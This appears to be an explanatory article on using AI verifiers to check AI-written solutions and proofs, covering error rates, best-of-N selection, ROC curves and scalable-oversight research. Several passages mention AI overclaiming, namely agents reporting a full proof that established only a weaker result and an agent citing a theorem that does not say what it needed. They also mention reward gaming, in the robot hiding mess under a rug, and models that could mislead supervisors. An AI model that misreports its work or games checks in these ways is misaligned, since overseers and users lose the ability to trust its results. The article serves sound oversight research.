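# Can AI verifiers check AI work on hard problems?

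## What it means for one AI to check another's work

AI verification of AI work means using one AI system to decide whether another system's answer to a problem is correct. The system that writes the answer is the *solver* (many papers say generator or prover). A *verifier* is anything that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a verdict or a score. Interest in AI verifiers has grown because AI systems now produce answers faster than people can judge them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026, about half of them unverified at the time. Within days, three had been withdrawn because of a sign error, and fourteen more had needed revision.

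In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) regard that release as pollution and argue that human attention is finite and won't keep up with sorting such material. Mathematicians who are friendlier to the tools describe the same shortage of attention and have begun to use AI to ease it. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

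Suppose a model writes a forty-page proof that few people could referee, and a second model checks it and reports no errors. How much should that report increase our confidence that the proof is correct?

In October 2026, AI models repeatedly missed an error when checking a mathematical proof that originated with an AI. The proof concerned the Manin constant, a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves. Mathematicians had conjectured for more than fifty-five years that it always equals 1 or −1. *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves the conjecture with an argument that first came from ChatGPT-6 Pro, and the authors also published a log of the process. The AI agents initially reported a full solution, but the authors found that it established only a weaker statement. Once the argument was complete, Chi ran twelve independent checks on it with two frontier models, and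 all twelve passed it. Liu then used an older model to run OSVerify, a checking program Liu had helped build, and it found a false claim that affected three places in the text. The claim could be repaired, and the theorem stands.

### Why one problem yields many candidate solutions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A long proof takes thousands of these picks, and one different token on the first page may lead to a different lemma and a different proof, or to a mistake. Asking the same question a hundred times can therefore produce up to a hundred different texts.

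A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used zero for a single best guess and 0.7 for a hundred varied ones. In the work on the Manin constant, whole arguments varied too. Two sessions with different prompts ended in different arguments for the last remaining case, and the paper prints both.

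Generating many candidate answers is useful only if you can tell the good ones from the bad. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N candidates and keeps the one the verifier scores highest, so the quality of the result is limited by how well the verifier scores them.

### Exact checks, trained scorers and AI judges

Some checks are exact. A finished Sudoku grid is right if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once and the grid keeps the printed clues. A few lines of code can check this without any information about how the grid was produced. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, scored Sudoku by its rules and tasks with a single right answer by matching the solver's final answer against a key. Programmers check code by running it on test cases. For proofs, the exact check is a formal proof checker such as Lean,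 which relies on a definition of proof that Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits to David Hilbert. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A machine can check such a list line by line.

An exact check may still cover less than we want. Test cases try only the inputs that somebody thought of, and an answer key doesn't check the reasoning. A proof checker confirms the derivation, but El Louadi (2026) argues in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the checker cannot confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

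Outside such domains, something else has to do the checking. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances should track the truth, checking a candidate should take far less work than producing one, and a solver trained against it should not be able to systematically earn reward for false claims. According to the paper, only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games meet all three today, and human raters and AI models fail the third under enough optimisation pressure. Experiments would have to establish how much pressure it takes for each kind of verifier.

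One substitute is a trained scorer, a model that has learned from labelled examples to output a number. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of their training problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. Given a new solution, that model outputs the probability that it is correct. The labels have the same weakness as the answer key, because some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct.

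The other substitute is an *AI judge*, a language model that works through the solution in ordinary language and gives a verdict, without a reference answer or a formal proof checker. A general-purpose model can do this from a prompt, with no special training. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examines judges that write out a chain of reasoning before a one-word verdict, an approach that has outperformed older scorers that output only a number. People use AI judges to check research proofs written in English because a judge needs neither a formal version of the proof nor graded examples.

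### The two error rates, and verifier confidence

Suppose a solver fills in a hundred Sudoku puzzles and gets ten right. The share of correct grids, 10%, is the *base rate*. Suppose also that nobody has written the rule checker, so an AI judge checks the grids instead.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correct grids | 9 | 1 |
| 90 wrong grids | 18 | 72 |

The *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects, here 1 in 10, or 10%. The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong solutions that it passes, here 18 in 90, or 20%. The rule checker would score zero on both. Papers often call the false-acceptance rate the false positive rate, or report its complement, the true negative rate, which here is 80%.

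These rates look respectable, and yet only 9 of the 27 grids that passed are correct. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, the paper that introduced OSVerify, give a general formula for the number of passed candidates that a person must review for each correct one among them. With p for the base rate, a for the false-acceptance rate and r for the false-rejection rate, it is

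1 + (1 − p) × a / (p × (1 − r)).

For the hundred grids, this comes to 3. If the puzzles are harder, so that only 1% of the grids are correct, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the number rises to 23. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so a false-acceptance rate that would do little harm on homework can give reviewers of research too many wrong solutions to check. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this problem, because a verifier that rejects everything is right 99% of the time when only 1% of solutions are correct.

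*Verifier confidence* is a number used to rank candidates that have all passed, which a bare verdict cannot do. It can be, for example, a scorer's predicted probability or the share of repeated verdicts that are "correct". If a judge checks one proof sixteen times and passes it twelve times, the confidence is 0.75. Whoever uses the verifier then picks a cut-off. A higher cut-off lets fewer wrong solutions through but rejects more correct ones. Repetition measures how consistently a judge reaches a verdict, and a judge can be consistently wrong. The faulty Manin draft passed all of its first twelve checks, which gave it a confidence of 1.

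### Why a long proof may lack the Sudoku's easy check

The hope behind AI verification is that checking is easier than solving. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how hard a problem is to solve and how hard a proposed solution is to check. In Sudoku it is wide, since a solver may have to try many combinations where a checker makes one pass over the grid. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects the idea with two older ones: the psychologists' distinction between recalling something and recognising it, and the question in computer science of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. (Some papers use the same phrase for a measured quantity, the difference between the chance that at least one candidate is correct and the accuracy that selection reaches. "Selection shortfall" is a less confusing name for that.)

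Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are even harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it did people any good would take years. Wei also notes that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. A fair amount of the checking in familiar benchmarks is easy because somebody has already done this preparation.

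Nobody has prepared reference material for checking a new research proof. The verifier can't compare a final answer with a key either, because the conclusion is the statement the solver set out to prove, so it has to check the steps in between. When a proof is written in ordinary language, those steps leave gaps that the reader must fill, and they rely on results from other papers. One wrong step can invalidate the proof, so the verifier must be confident in every step before accepting it.

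Liu gives an example of how small the fault can be. An AI agent working on a question about algebraic groups needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Its instructions required it to quote every outside result in full, so it cited a related theorem from a freely available survey instead. The survey's proof of that theorem refers to the book, but the theorem as stated in the survey does not contain the assertion the agent needed. Because the citation looks normal, a referee has to open the survey and compare the theorem with the agent's claim to catch the fault.

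### Where the question came from

Dario Amodei and colleagues named the wider problem *scalable oversight* in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their running example was a robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers want an office that would please the user after a few hours of close inspection, but no one can spend hours on every training example. They rely instead on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under the rug. The user could judge the office well given an afternoon, so the limit in this example is time.

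Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a practical reason to use verifiers, since language models in 2021 still failed at school word problems of two to eight steps. Sampling 100 solutions and keeping the one the verifier scored highest improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger. With their smaller model, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the greater risk, in a wider search, of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Language models now solve these problems easily, but the same concern applies to any verifier that makes mistakes.

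*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability. It addresses how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, in which case more time no longer helps. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both the high cost of human evaluation and the problem of work too complex for people to evaluate. Methods for dealing with these difficulties have largely been confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

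### What people can check, and at what cost

Cost and ability separate three situations, and a result from one does not carry over to another by itself.

People can easily check AI answers to some problems. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of such problems, from Sudoku to school mathematics and science questions, all with known answers or simple rules for checking them. Other answers take much more work to check. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, it took a group of nine mathematicians to verify and explain the argument.

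There are also arguments, plans and programs that nobody can check, because they have no exact check and are beyond the best people in the field. Length alone does not put a result in this class. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 is a Lean file of about 17 million lines, far more than any person will read, but Lean can check it.

To measure a verifier's errors, experimenters need to know the correct verdicts, so most experiments use work that people can check, whether easily or with great effort. The experimenters hide the answer key or the experts' grades from the verifier, collect its verdicts, and then compare the two to count the errors. To imitate work that nobody can check, they give the verifier work it is poorly equipped to check. Nie and colleagues, for example, deliberately used weak models as judges and withheld both the reference solutions and the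 proof assistant Lean.

Bowman and colleagues tested this with people, using a design known as sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. Experts give no help and only grade the outcome at the end. The trial run was a simpler version that used multiple-choice questions, with existing answer keys in place of the experts. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

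Such results may not carry over to work that nobody can check. A weak judge on a problem that experts understand may make different errors from a strong judge on a problem that no one understands. Bowman and colleagues also had in mind models that try to mislead their supervisors, and a test set of ordinary wrong answers doesn't include such attempts. Every judge also needs a cut-off, which Nie and colleagues suggest estimating from a small sample of solutions whose correctness is known, or borrowing from a similar set of problems. When nobody can check the work, there is no such sample, so the cut-off has to come from easier problems, which may not be similar enough.

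## Theory: what picking from many attempts can and cannot achieve

Some limits on picking from many attempts follow from arithmetic alone, so they apply to any verifier and any problem. The simplest case is a verifier that makes no mistakes.

### Coverage

If a solver gets a problem right with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. Over N independent attempts the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds, called *coverage*, is

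1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct, called coverage, is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An exact check finds a correct solution whenever there is one, so the system's accuracy equals its coverage. Selection alone can't raise accuracy above coverage, because a verifier can only pick from the solutions the solver wrote.

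The formula holds for one problem at a time. Applied to a whole benchmark with the average success rate as p, it gives numbers that are too high. Suppose a solver succeeds 2% of the time on half the problems in a set and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, so the formula gives 63% coverage after 100 attempts per problem. The actual figure is 43%, and no number of attempts solves more than half the set. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this overstatement occurs whenever difficulty varies, and that true coverage levels off at the share of problems the solver can ever solve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with an average success rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. The formula gives 96% coverage after ten attempts. Calculating from the success rate on each problem gives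 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The assumption that attempts are independent is less of a worry. For a given problem, separate samples from the same prompt are separate random draws, and Bay and Yearick report almost no dependence between them. This does not apply to an agent that reads its earlier attempts before making the next one.

### A verifier that makes mistakes

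Now replace the exact check with an AI judge. Keep p at 1%, and let the judge accept a = 5% of wrong solutions and reject r = 5% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct, and the judge passes 95 of those. It also passes 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. So 590 solutions pass and 95 of them are correct, which is 16%. In symbols, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, known as the verifier's *precision*, is

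p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a).

A reviewer who reads every solution that passed will read about 6.2 for each correct one. That number is 1 divided by the precision, which is a shorter form of Nie and colleagues' review-cost formula.

Halving the false-acceptance rate to 2.5% cuts the reading from 6.2 solutions to 3.6, while halving the false-rejection rate cuts it only to 6.1, though it also keeps two or three more of the hundred correct solutions. Nie and colleagues therefore propose that users first decide what share of correct solutions they are willing to lose, then make the false-acceptance rate as low as possible within that limit. If users accept losing a share t, the reading is at most 1 + a/(p(1 − t)) solutions.

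For more than half of the accepted solutions to be correct, the false-acceptance rate must be below p(1 − r)/(1 − p), which is roughly the base rate. A judge for our solver can therefore pass at most about one wrong solution in a hundred. If the solver succeeded once in ten thousand attempts, the limit would be about one in ten thousand. Harder problems need stricter judges, but a judge is also more likely to lack the ability to assess solutions to them.

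In practice, a and r vary from problem to problem, though the analysis above treats them as constants. Iyengar found that forecasts based on pooled error rates are inaccurate because judges' accuracy depends on how difficult the problem is.

### Checking twice

A second judge can raise precision by rechecking the solutions that the first judge passed. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it passes about 25 of the 495 wrong solutions (5%) and about 90 of the 95 correct ones (95%). Precision rises from 16% to 78%, and a third independent check would raise it to 99%. But if the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 590 solutions and precision stays at 16%.

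Real judges fall somewhere in between, and a small overlap is enough to limit precision severely. If one in a hundred wrong solutions fools every judge every time, 99 of the 9,900 wrong solutions survive any number of checks. Even if all 100 correct solutions survive too, precision can't rise above about 50%.

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q of passing any single check. With enough checks, a majority vote accepts every candidate with q above one half and rejects every candidate with q below it. Repetition therefore removes chance from the verdict, but wrong candidates that usually fool the judge still pass, and precision can even fall. For example, if 6% of wrong solutions contain a mistake that the judge misses four times out of five, and the judge nearly always rejects the others, a single check accepts about 5% of wrong solutions. A majority vote over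 many checks accepts the full 6%. It also raises the acceptance rate for correct solutions from 95% to 100%, but this is a smaller proportional increase, so precision falls from 16% to 14%. In general, a majority vote lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar found that real AI judges met this condition on the MATH-500 benchmark but not on GPQA.

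### Why more attempts don't help past a point

Another use of a pass-or-fail verifier is *rejection sampling*, in which the solver keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one. In the running example the judge accepts 5.9% of all candidates. The chance of submitting a correct solution within N attempts is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all, multiplied by the precision:

precision × (1 − (1 − 0.059)^N).

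Iyengar proves this formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. The formula also holds for a system that takes the first accepted candidate.

| Attempts | Coverage | Judge accepts something | Submitted solution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 95% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 16% |
| 500 | 99% | 100% | 16% |

With 500 attempts, at least one is almost certainly correct, but the system still submits a wrong one five times out of six, a selection shortfall of 83 percentage points. With ten attempts, the shortfall is under 3 points, so a small trial would have made this judge look nearly perfect. Lu and colleagues use the same limit to define "verifier gain", the improvement over the solver's unaided accuracy that unlimited resampling would bring. In this example, the verifier gain is 15 points.

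Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that many attempts by a cheap model can't always replace a strong model, because resampling can't lower the chance that an accepted solution is wrong. If a stronger model is right 20% of the time on a single attempt, our solver and judge, at 16%, will never catch up with it, even with unlimited free computing.

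The experiments used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original test cases served as the verifier, and much larger hidden test sets determined whether a program was actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Many of the weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

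Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and giving up earned nothing. When the penalty was 4 points, the best policy for each of the four models shown was to stop after at most five attempts. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the solver finishes the easy ones quickly, so a task that is still unsolved after several rejections is probably hard. On hard tasks, a larger share of the programs that pass is wrong.

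In their theoretical model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% are hard, with a 13% success rate. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If it accepts the first attempt, the program is correct 84% of the time. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. An accepted second attempt is therefore correct only 58% of the time, and an accepted third 42%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the solver should stop after two attempts.

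The ceiling applies whenever the false-acceptance rate on a problem stays above zero, so it doesn't apply to an exact check. The comparison of weak and strong models is an empirical result based on human-written tests, short programs and models from 2024. A judge's error rates may also change with the solver. On three sets of coding tasks, Iyengar found that verifiers accept a larger share of wrong solutions when the solver is more capable, presumably because a better solver's mistakes are harder to spot. The argument also treats the verifier's verdicts as fixed, but if a verifier outputs a score, its user can raise the cut-off.

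### Raising the cut-off

Each cut-off gives a false-acceptance rate F, which is the share of wrong solutions that pass, and a share T = 1 − r of correct solutions that pass. Plotting T against F for every cut-off gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The curve runs from the lower left, where the cut-off is so high that almost nothing passes, to the upper right corner, where everything passes. The judge in the running example is at F = 5%, T = 95%.

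Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for any one problem, the base rate and this curve determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. The accuracy of rejection sampling is the precision, pT / (pT + (1 − p)F), and dividing top and bottom by F shows that it depends only on p and the ratio T/F. Checking multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by T/F. Our judge multiplies them by 95/5 = 19, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, or a 16% chance.

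On the plot, T/F is the slope of a straight line from the lower left corner to the judge's current point. As the cut-off rises, the point slides along the curve towards that corner, and the slope of the line approaches the slope of the curve at the corner itself. Call that slope m. With unlimited attempts and an ever stricter cut-off, accuracy therefore approaches

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

At p = 1%, a slope of 19 gives 16% accuracy, a slope of 99 gives 50%, and a slope of 891 gives 90%. Accuracy can escape this limit and reach 100% only if some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, in which case the curve starts above zero.

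Two imaginary judges show how much hangs on that corner. Both accept 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones at the original cut-off, and they behave identically at every lower cut-off. Judge A gives a top score to half of the correct solutions and to only one wrong solution in a thousand. Judge B's scores above the original cut-off carry no further information, so raising it gains nothing. Here is the accuracy of best-of-N with each judge, at p = 1%:

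| Candidates | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 17 | 13% | 10% |
| 100 | 42% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 16% |

Telling the judges apart with five candidates would take a very large experiment. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of a scorer, doesn't separate them well either, at 0.96 for A and 0.95 for B. This area is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. Together with the base rate, it determines accuracy when there are two candidates, but it is a poor guide to accuracy with a thousand.

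Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy measured up to a given budget doesn't determine accuracy at larger budgets. Among verifiers that fit the same measurements equally well, some go on to reach 100% accuracy and others fall to zero. If the curve is concave, meaning that it gets steadily flatter from left to right, the accuracy of rejection sampling can't fall as the budget grows, but the measurements still can't distinguish between perfect accuracy later on and no further improvement. A rising accuracy graph is therefore weak evidence that more computing will keep helping. Measuring the slope at the corner directly requires many labelled solutions, since observing even ten false acceptances at a rate of one in a thousand takes about 10,000 labelled wrong solutions.

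### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

A stricter cut-off requires more attempts. At its original cut-off, judge A accepts 5.9% of candidates, so rejection sampling takes 17 attempts on average. If judge A accepts only candidates with its top scores, accuracy rises to 83%, but the average rises to 167 attempts.

If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts. With judge B and 17 attempts, it reaches 16%, compared with 10% for best-of-N. Best-of-N always draws N candidates, even if the first is excellent, and has to return one of them even if all are bad. Rejection sampling stops once it accepts a candidate, so it can use fewer attempts on lucky runs and more on unlucky ones.

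To see how best-of-N goes wrong, pick one of the N candidates. It is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a wrong candidate at the point F on the curve, let ψ(F) be the chance that another random candidate scores lower, which is (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T). It wins if all N − 1 rivals score lower. Averaging over the possible values of F and adding up over the N candidates gives the formula that Dorner and colleagues prove for the accuracy of best-of-N:

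1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

For a perfect verifier, T is always 1 and the formula reduces to coverage. When N is large, ψ(F)^(N−1) is close to zero except where F is tiny, so only the strict end of the curve matters, and best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling.

Best-of-N remains popular for practical reasons. Users know in advance how much compute it will take, can draw all the candidates in parallel and don't have to choose a cut-off.

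The theorems cover a single problem with a fixed solver and scorer. Dorner and colleagues checked them on individual school mathematics questions by sampling and scoring 1,000 answers to each, and the predicted accuracies came close to the observed ones. The theorems don't guarantee the same results for a benchmark average, which mixes many problems with different base rates and curves. The results did carry over to the whole test set, where two judges of different sizes did equally well on small budgets but differed on larger ones, much like A and B.

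### When more candidates make the answer worse

With Judge B, extra computing brings no gain but does no harm. With Cobbe's word-problem verifier, accuracy fell once the number of candidates passed 400. Dorner and colleagues show that when answers are either right or wrong, the accuracy of best-of-N can fall as N grows only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave. The slope of the curve at a given score is the ratio of how common that score is among correct solutions to how common it is among wrong ones. A curve that isn't concave therefore has a stretch where a higher score means a solution is less likely to be correct. If that stretch is at the very top of the scale, the selected solutions will come from it when N is large.

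How could a scorer that is good on average be bad at the top? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest score among the correct solutions and the highest among the wrong ones. Suppose that both kinds of score follow bell curves, with correct solutions averaging 1.5 and wrong ones averaging 0, but with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. At N = 90 that is 3 standard deviations, which puts the best correct solution at 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 and the best wrong one at 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Beyond this point the wrong solutions pull ahead because their scores are more spread out, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. In general the crossover comes at about

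N = exp(d² / (2e²)),

where d is the difference between the two averages and e the difference between the two standard deviations. This is a rough guide, and it leaves out the base rate. When correct solutions are rare, the best of them comes from far fewer draws, so wrong solutions will overtake them earlier.

Yano and colleagues suggest estimating the crossover without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher average represents the correct solutions. This seems unlikely to work when only 1% of solutions are correct, because that curve could easily represent persuasive wrong solutions instead.

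Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular shape for the scores. They assume only that the scorer's average squared error on the solver's ordinary output is small, and call it ε². Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short of a good reference solver by at most

C/N + ε√N.

C measures how much more often the reference solver produces good answers than the solver does. If the reference always answers correctly by drawing only from the solver's own correct solutions, C is 1/p, or 100 in the running example. The first term shrinks as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows because best-of-N can return a given answer up to N times as often as the solver writes it, which magnifies the scorer's mistakes on rare answers. The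 paper also constructs cases in which the harm grows like ε√N, so the second term is not just the result of a loose proof.

Suppose a solver is correct 1% of the time, and a scorer gives 0.9 to correct solutions and 0 to nearly all wrong ones, but one candidate in 10,000 is a wrong solution that scores a perfect 1. This scorer is excellent on ordinary output, and best-of-N with it is right 63% of the time at N = 100 and 94% at N = 500. Accuracy then falls to 90% at N = 1,000, 37% at N = 10,000 and practically zero at N = 100,000. The coverage formula also applies to the wrong solutions that score 1, so one is more likely to appear among the candidates as N grows, and best-of-N selects it whenever it appears.

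### Pessimistic selection

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose limits how far any score can raise the chance of returning a candidate. They call it pessimism because it treats a high score on a rare answer with suspicion. The method first draws N candidates and gives each one a weight,

(score − λ) / β, or zero if that is negative.

The user sets β, and the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through candidates one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The chance of returning a given solution is roughly its weight times the chance that the solver writes it. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise the weights, so a larger N gives a rare mistake no further advantage.

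In the example, setting β to 0.0014 makes λ about 0.76. The persuasive wrong solution then has a weight of about 170, and each correct solution about 98. The method returns the wrong one 0.01% × 170 = 1.7% of the time and a correct one about 98% of the time. These rates hold at N = 100,000 and beyond. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. They also prove that, under their assumptions, no method can do better than this one with the best β by more than a constant factor.

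β is hard to choose because its best value is on the order of ε/√C, and ε and C are both unknown without labelled examples. At β = 0.05, the method in the example would spread its choices too widely and be right only 19% of the time.

The advantage of pessimistic selection over best-of-N also depends on how bad the scorer is. One test used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to solve school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four scorers, best-of-N over 8,192 candidates was 5.6% less accurate than a single attempt, while pessimistic selection with a tuned β was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest scorer, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimistic selection 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

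In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the case against best-of-N is weaker than it looked. Huang and colleagues, including Block, had judged a method by its average true reward and a scorer by its squared error. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already optimal if a method is judged by how often its chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and a scorer by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion for answers that are simply right or wrong. This is consistent with the example, where best-of-N at N = 500 comes within 4 points of pessimistic selection.

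Both papers find that best-of-N still goes wrong when N is too large. Sriraman and Block offer a simpler variant, which also limits the influence of rare candidates and provably doesn't get worse as N grows. Anyone who prefers plain best-of-N needs labelled solutions to choose N, just as they would to choose a cut-off.

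## Experiments on choosing the best of many candidate solutions

In a selection experiment, a solver writes a fixed number of candidates for every problem in a test, and a selection method picks one of them. The resulting accuracy means little unless it is compared with two other figures. The first is coverage, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could have reached with those candidates. The second is the accuracy of a *majority vote*, also called self-consistency, which picks the most common final answer and needs no verifier.

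A majority vote can be right even when most candidates are wrong. If a solver reaches the correct answer 40% of the time and scatters its failures across a dozen wrong answers, a vote over a few hundred candidates will almost always be right. But if it reaches the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, adding candidates makes the vote more likely to be wrong. A verifier can help most in cases like this, where a wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

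In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen measured how far the vote falls short of coverage. With 100 attempts per question by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the vote scored 82.3% on the mathematics test MATH500, while coverage was 98.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote scored 45.5% and coverage was 82.8%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the GPQA figures were 30.7% and 95.2%. The weaker model surprisingly has the higher coverage, probably because the questions are multiple-choice and a model that varies its guesses enough will land on the right letter at least once in 100 attempts. Coverage on such tests therefore includes lucky guesses, whose reasoning gives a verifier little evidence that the answer is right.

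### From scores to written critiques

Cobbe and colleagues trained their scorer on one label per solution. Later papers such as *V-STaR* (2024) call it an outcome-supervised reward model. The label does not show where a solution went wrong, whereas Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained scorers on a label for every step. To rank whole solutions, the step scores must be combined into one number, often by taking the lowest, since one bad step can ruin a solution.

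To compare the two kinds of training fairly, Lightman and colleagues used a large step scorer in place of human labellers, then trained smaller scorers on the same solutions with different labels. With 500 candidates per problem, the scorers trained on step labels picked correct solutions most often, whatever the amount of training data. Among the scorers trained on one label per solution, those trained on the large scorer's labels did better than those trained on labels from an answer key, which are based only on the final answer. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that step scorers reached 78.2% accuracy on the MATH test set, well above outcome scorers.

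The verifier in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) writes a critique of the solution and then "yes" or "no", instead of outputting only a number. The probability of "yes" is the score. The user can also sample several critiques of the same solution and average the scores. Most verifiers in more recent selection experiments work roughly this way.

### Weighing the solver's votes against the verifier's

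In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a verifier that reasons at length about a solution before giving its verdict. They rewarded it whenever its verdict agreed with an answer key. They left out problems on which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because a verifier could do well on those just by estimating how hard the problem was.

Their selection rule uses both the solver's votes and the verifier's verdicts. It first groups the candidates by final answer. Suppose there are N candidates and the verifier gives M verdicts on each. An answer a that N_a candidates reached gets the score

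r(a) − α × ln(NM) / (N_a × M + 1),

where r(a) is the share of verdicts on those candidates that say "correct", and α is a constant that Shi and Jin set to 0.1. The highest score wins. The subtracted term is a penalty for thin evidence, and it shrinks as an answer collects more verdicts.

For example, a verifier might give one verdict on each of 16 candidates. One candidate reaches the answer 204, and the verifier accepts it. Ten reach 113, and the verifier accepts nine of them. After the penalty, 204 scores 1 − 0.139 = 0.861 and 113 scores 0.9 − 0.025 = 0.875, so 113 wins. If the verifier instead gives 16 verdicts on each candidate and the shares of acceptances stay the same, 204 wins by 0.967 to 0.897, because 16 acceptances in a row are much less likely to be a fluke than one. A very large α would turn the rule into a majority vote, and α = 0 would leave only the average verdict. Like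 Huang and colleagues' pessimistic selection, the rule limits high scores on rare answers, but its penalty shrinks as the number of verdicts grows.

Shi and Jin tested pessimistic selection on AIME 2025, an American school competition with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers. A single attempt by the solver, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was right 54.2% of the time, and the majority vote levelled off at 70% (21 problems). With 256 candidates and 64 verifier verdicts on each, pessimistic selection reached 83.3% (25 problems). Coverage, the score a perfect selector would get, was 93.3% (28 problems).

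On four of the problems, only one of the 256 candidates was correct. Heimdall picked the correct candidate for one of these problems, which no vote among the candidates could have done. The three problems it missed required spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model Heimdall was built from. More verdicts would probably not have helped, since the accuracy of Heimdall's combined verdicts on AIME 2025 levelled off at about 96%. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to biases in the model.

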